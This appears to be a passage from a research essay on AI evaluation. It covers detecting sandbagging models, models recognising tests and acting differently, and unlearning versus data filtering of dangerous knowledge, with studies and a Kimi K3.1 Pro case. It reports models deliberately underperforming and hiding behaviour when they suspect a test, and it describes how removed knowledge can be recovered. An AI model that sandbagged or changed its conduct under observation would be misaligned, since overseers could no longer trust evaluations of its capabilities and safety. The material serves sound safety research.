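The team was right about one of the five models in the first round and two in the second. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at least two right about 80% of the time. The numbers exaggerate the team's real confidence, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model. The trial also can't provide a general detection rate, because it involved only one team and five models.

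Testers can mistake real inability for sandbagging when they overestimate what a model can do. Yew was a copy of a small model that wasn't sandbagging, padded to look larger. The team found Yew's failures suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better, even though they had the same small model available for comparison.

Cedar fooled the team at first because it was trained to imitate a real weaker model. In an earlier practice round, the two sandbagging models were trained on examples of a model told to underperform. The team caught one by reading its answers, grew moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. That round also had simpler harmless models, so the sandbaggers' training doesn't fully explain the difference in results. But the difference supports the worry that detection methods developed on instructed underperformance will look better than they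 are.

Incomplete bracketing can help an examiner detect hidden knowledge. In the forecasting experiment by Li and colleagues, models told to forget later events kept about half of the advantage they got from knowing them, and a model feigning ignorance of something dangerous might reveal some of its knowledge in a similar way. But examiners can't rely on this as models improve. A model that could bracket a privileged email completely would probably also be better at feigning ignorance. Cedar's answers already gave the team no useful evidence. Its internal activity did show signs of deception on many tasks, but the team didn't trust them, partly because harmless habits in other models triggered the same detector.

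Training worked better because it doesn't depend on the model leaking anything. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct worked example from a test restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that test, although the team ran out of time to try this on Oak during the game. Training is less useful for showing that a model was sandbagging, because it can also improve performance the model wasn't hiding. Baobab, which hid nothing, improved by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and Oak improved by 35 points on a task where it had hidden only about 13. But for a developer choosing safeguards, knowing what a model can do matters more than knowing whether it was sandbagging. It is unknown whether training would work as well on a model that sandbagged for its own reasons, since password-locked models may be easier to unlock.

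### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators have already had reason to doubt some tests of conduct because models recognised them. Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. In the passage of its report that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that the model often said it was being tested, so the company didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of another leading model for the same reason.

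Making a test more realistic only partly stops models from recognising it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated coding assistant and asked models to distinguish its transcripts from those of real use at the institute. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. But models could still distinguish scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research from real use. Across the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first. For a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

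The task probably gave the test away, since few people ask a model to do anything so consequential. Souly and colleagues note that this wouldn't matter if a model would be equally suspicious of the same request in real life, but nobody knows whether it would be.

Newer models are better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Their AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. UK AISI reported that every model it tested in a later study, including Claude Mythos Preview, could reliably tell the study's scenarios from real use when asked.

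These figures measure what models can do when someone raises the possibility of a test, not how often they consider it unprompted. They are also reliable only if the models answer honestly, which is hard to assume in research on sandbagging.

A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it believes the situation is real. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal in six open models that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions gave no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style between the two sets of prompts, and it barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

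There is less evidence about whether an instruction can overcome a model's belief that it is being tested. The closest evidence comes from security exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real.

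Anthropic edited the evidence and reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript. Making it clearer that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that an instruction to "treat this as real" could change what a model writes more than how it acts. But Anthropic changed the evidence rather than telling the model to disregard a belief. Its analysis of the model's internal activity also gave weak signs that Mythos 5 was less sure it was in a simulation than it said.

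To measure the instruction's effect properly, researchers would need to compare a model's responses to the same request in real use, in a recognisable test, and in that test with "treat this as real" added. None of these studies made that comparison. The instruction might even backfire by signalling a test, since people seldom need to say that their requests are real.

OpenAI researchers have tried removing the signs of a test instead. According to *EvalDetectBench*, they take a real conversation, delete the assistant's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. This leaves the model with much less to disregard, but it can't test situations that haven't yet come up in real use, including many dangerous ones.

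## Removing knowledge from a model instead of telling it to ignore it

If a model lacks a piece of knowledge, nobody has to worry whether it is ignoring that knowledge properly or hiding it from an examiner. Developers have therefore tried to produce models that lack dangerous or private information, either by keeping it out of the training data or by removing it afterwards.

Keeping material out of the training data is like excluding evidence before a trial. Simulated ignorance, at the other extreme, relies on a prompt telling the model to ignore what it knows, much like a judge's instruction to disregard evidence. Asai and colleagues found that this often fails even when the prompt is carefully worded.

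Unlearning, which comes between the two, means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. It has no human counterpart, because a court can't delete a confession from a juror's memory.

The blinded baseline for unlearning is a model trained from scratch on everything except the unwanted material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that try to match this model. Many papers instead count a method as successful if the model stops giving the right answers. A model that refuses every question would pass that test, but a model that never saw the material would still get some answers partly right. The lowest score is therefore not the best, just as a score far below chance does not indicate real amnesia.

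### How unlearning works

One of the simplest methods runs ordinary training in reverse. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its loss measures how badly it did:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct word)

Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of where Ana Ruiz, an invented woman, works. After the words "Ana Ruiz works for", the model gives the right company a probability of 80%, so its loss, which rises as that probability falls, is 0.22. Unlearning raises the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to lower the loss.

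The developer collects a "forget set" of texts about Ruiz's job and a "retain set" of other texts that the model should still handle well. At each step, a program works out how small changes to the parameters would affect the loss on both sets, and makes the changes that reduce this total:

total = −(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods of this form. The number λ is the weight the developer gives the retain set. If λ is 0, nothing protects the model's other abilities, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) notes that the model then collapses.

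After many steps, the probability of the right company might fall to 0.1%, a loss of 6.9. But if the company is a large local employer, a model that had never read about Ruiz might give it 2%, a loss of 3.9. The unlearned model would then have overcorrected, much as Claude did when it avoided a secret number.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found this overshooting in a controlled experiment. Methods that raise the loss on the material pushed it far above that of a model never trained on the material. Methods that restored the model's earlier predictions came about twice as close to that never-trained model. But these methods need a copy of the model from before it learned the material, and a developer may have no useful copy if the material appeared throughout training.

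Another family of methods disrupts the model's internal representation of the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one called circuit breaking. It trains the model to keep its original internal activity on harmless text, but to shift that activity in an unrelated direction on the forbidden text so that later stages of processing can't use it.

Both objectives only train the model to process certain texts badly. A small change that blocks the knowledge from reaching the answer may achieve that without removing the knowledge.

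### Removed or only suppressed

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that unlearning suppresses knowledge more than it removes it. Xu and colleagues tested a small open model, Yi-6B, on research abstracts and computer code. One method raised the model's loss on the forget set, the material it was meant to unlearn, while keeping its other predictions close to the original. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. In later tests it returned to about 77%, regaining roughly three quarters or more of the lost accuracy.

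The method wasn't very selective either. It lowered accuracy on the retain set by 7 to 13 points, about as much as on the forget set. Accuracy with a second method also ended up at about 77%, but that method had lowered it by less than five points, so we can learn little from its recovery.

Other studies have found that models recover part of what they unlearned. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that over half of the lost performance on forgotten English material came back. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using unlearning to make a model behave like a teachable beginner. The model regained much, but not all, of what it had lost, and the shortfall grew with the amount removed.

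A model that never had the knowledge might also pick some of it up during the test, so recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. Researchers can check for this by giving the same test to a model retrained without the material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison for a newer method. Knowledge returned more slowly than it did after older methods, but the retrained model was even more resistant.

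Sometimes rewording a question is enough to bring the knowledge back. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently worded questions about the same claims. A developer who tested only the original wording would think the claims had been removed.

Looking inside the model can give a better answer than reading its output. Lee and colleagues take a model that has the knowledge and replace its activity at one layer with the activity of another model reading the same text. They then see how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. They do this first with a model that never had the material and then with the unlearned one:

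share erased = (fall with the unlearned model) / (fall with the never-trained model)

If the falls are 0.5 and 2.0, the share erased is 0.25 and the remaining effect is 0.75. Lee and colleagues combine the results from the layers that hold the knowledge and limit each to between 0 and 1, so the score can't show overcorrection.

In the smallest model tested, the score was 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00 when 10%, 50% and all of the target material had been left out of training. The score also distinguished models trained with the material from models trained without it, with an AUROC of 0.97. A common test that measures how closely an answer matches the correct wording reached only 0.72, but another test based on output reached 0.95, so output can still provide some evidence. The main comparison used a model with only a billion parameters and facts about invented authors, which may be easier to trace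 than knowledge of a whole science.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used a different internal method and reached a similar conclusion about most unlearning techniques. The information remained recoverable in the middle layers even when the output suggested it was gone.

### Leaving the material out of training

Filtering the training data has worked better, but few outsiders can afford to study it because it means training models from scratch. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that large companies could do such work but reveal little about it. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

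O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. Their stronger filter discarded documents that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8–9% of the data. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents late in training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no overall loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the knowledge as models with safeguards added after training.

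The missing knowledge was hard to test for, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test, a four-way multiple-choice exam. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50%, so a model that knew no biology could have scored almost as well. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the alternatives, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

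They also tried training models on false information about biological threats, expecting this to make the knowledge even harder to restore. It gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have made the models more familiar with biology in general, and so helped them guess.

A more cautious filter had a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so two thirds of the advantage over guessing remained. The filter may have missed some documents, and ordinary science may have been enough to answer some questions. The researchers chose a setting that caused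 no significant loss on tests of useful abilities. Overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology.

A developer can delete only the dangerous words from training documents and keep the rest, as a court does when it redacts a police interview. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. On medical text, such a model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging, although the leading commercial models are vastly larger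 than any in the experiment.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot used data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data but kept general coding skills, because it didn't want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

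Moonshot used an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws to compare versions of the model trained with and without the cuts. The table gives the results that Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the data removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

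The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. With K3 as the baseline, the remaining effect is about 0.8. K3 is not a true blinded baseline, though, because the new model is also better at programming in general, and a good programmer can work out a lot about breaking software.

The timing of the cuts may also have limited their effect. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed the data from two later stages of training and that the new model has the same base as K3. The new model therefore probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training data. This is more like excluding further evidence halfway through a trial than excluding evidence before it starts.

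Whether the cuts succeeded depends on their purpose. The model is still very good at hacking, but the cuts put it below DeepSeek's rival open model, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Scoring below that rival was closer to what Moonshot had promised.

### How removed knowledge comes back

Unlearning began as a way for people to withdraw their personal data from a trained system. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) questions its later use to remove dangerous knowledge, because a capable model can relearn that knowledge while answering a question.

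They give the example of a model that must not reason about tigers. In their simplified world, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer can remove every trace of tigers from the training data, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user who describes a big, striped cat gives the model the idea of a tiger. This works even on a model that never learned about tigers, so a better unlearning method can't prevent it.

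O'Brien and colleagues showed the same thing with real models. They wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and asked models each one with and without the abstract in the context. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. However, no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

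A model can also recover a removed fact without being given it, by inferring it from facts that remain. Suppose a developer removes the name of Ruiz's employer from a model but leaves information about which laboratory she runs and which company owns it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) found that models can often recover unlearned facts through this sort of reasoning. Its proposed method maps the facts that support the unwanted one and removes enough of them to block every inference to it, while trying to spare unrelated knowledge. Here, the developer would also have to remove the information about either Ruiz's laboratory or its owner.

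Courts have less reason to worry that excluded information can be inferred from what remains, because the rules of evidence restrict which sources jurors may use and leave them free to reach the same conclusion from others. If jurors never hear a confession but work out from the fingerprints that the defendant is guilty, the trial has gone as it should. A person who asks a company to delete her data may be in a similar position, since a model retrained without the data could still make some correct inferences about her. But a developer trying to prevent weapons research cares about the conclusion, however the model reaches it.

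Once the model has read or inferred the missing fact, it has the knowledge again, and the developer must rely on an instruction, on training the model to refuse, or on a filter that checks requests and answers. The ability to restore knowledge this way can be useful when the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and supply it from a database only to trusted users.

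### The costs of removal

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can remove useful knowledge too, because the same virology helps people design pathogens and make vaccines. A company that wants one model for the public and another for a biosecurity laboratory would have to train both, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a cheaper approach that AE Studio and the company developed together. The researchers add a removable module to the model for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology module changes, though the model can still draw on its general knowledge. Afterwards, a developer can delete each module or keep it for trusted users, so one training run with four modules gives sixteen versions of the model.

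In models of up to five billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do dangerous tasks. Anthropic hasn't used the method in Claude. The method may also fail for skills that are too closely tied to general knowledge, as hacking seems to be to programming. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a related method was better than filtering at balancing the removal of knowledge with the preservation of the rest, though it required more computing.

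Unlearning avoids retraining, but privacy requests arrive one after another, and the damage from repeated unlearning can accumulate. Xu and colleagues found that it often ruined a model's performance on everything. In some cases further training restored performance, including on the material the model was supposed to have forgotten, while in others the damage was permanent. Only one case in their study looked like lasting removal without wider harm.

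Proving that knowledge is absent is even harder, because a model can score poorly on a test and still have the knowledge. Lee and colleagues' method requires a model that never learned the material, and a developer who had such a model at full size could release that one instead.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for signs in a model's internal activity of whether it knows a subject. They compared its activity on a question with its activity on the same question with the identifying details removed. They expected the differences to point in similar directions for a subject the model knows and to scatter for one it doesn't. Their measures separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about invented authors in all ten models they tested. This is promising, but questions about a single fictional world might cluster more tightly than questions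 about unrelated authors even in a model that knew neither. After unlearning, the measures were only moderately related to how much knowledge later tests recovered, and more scatter went with more recovery on some tests and less on others.
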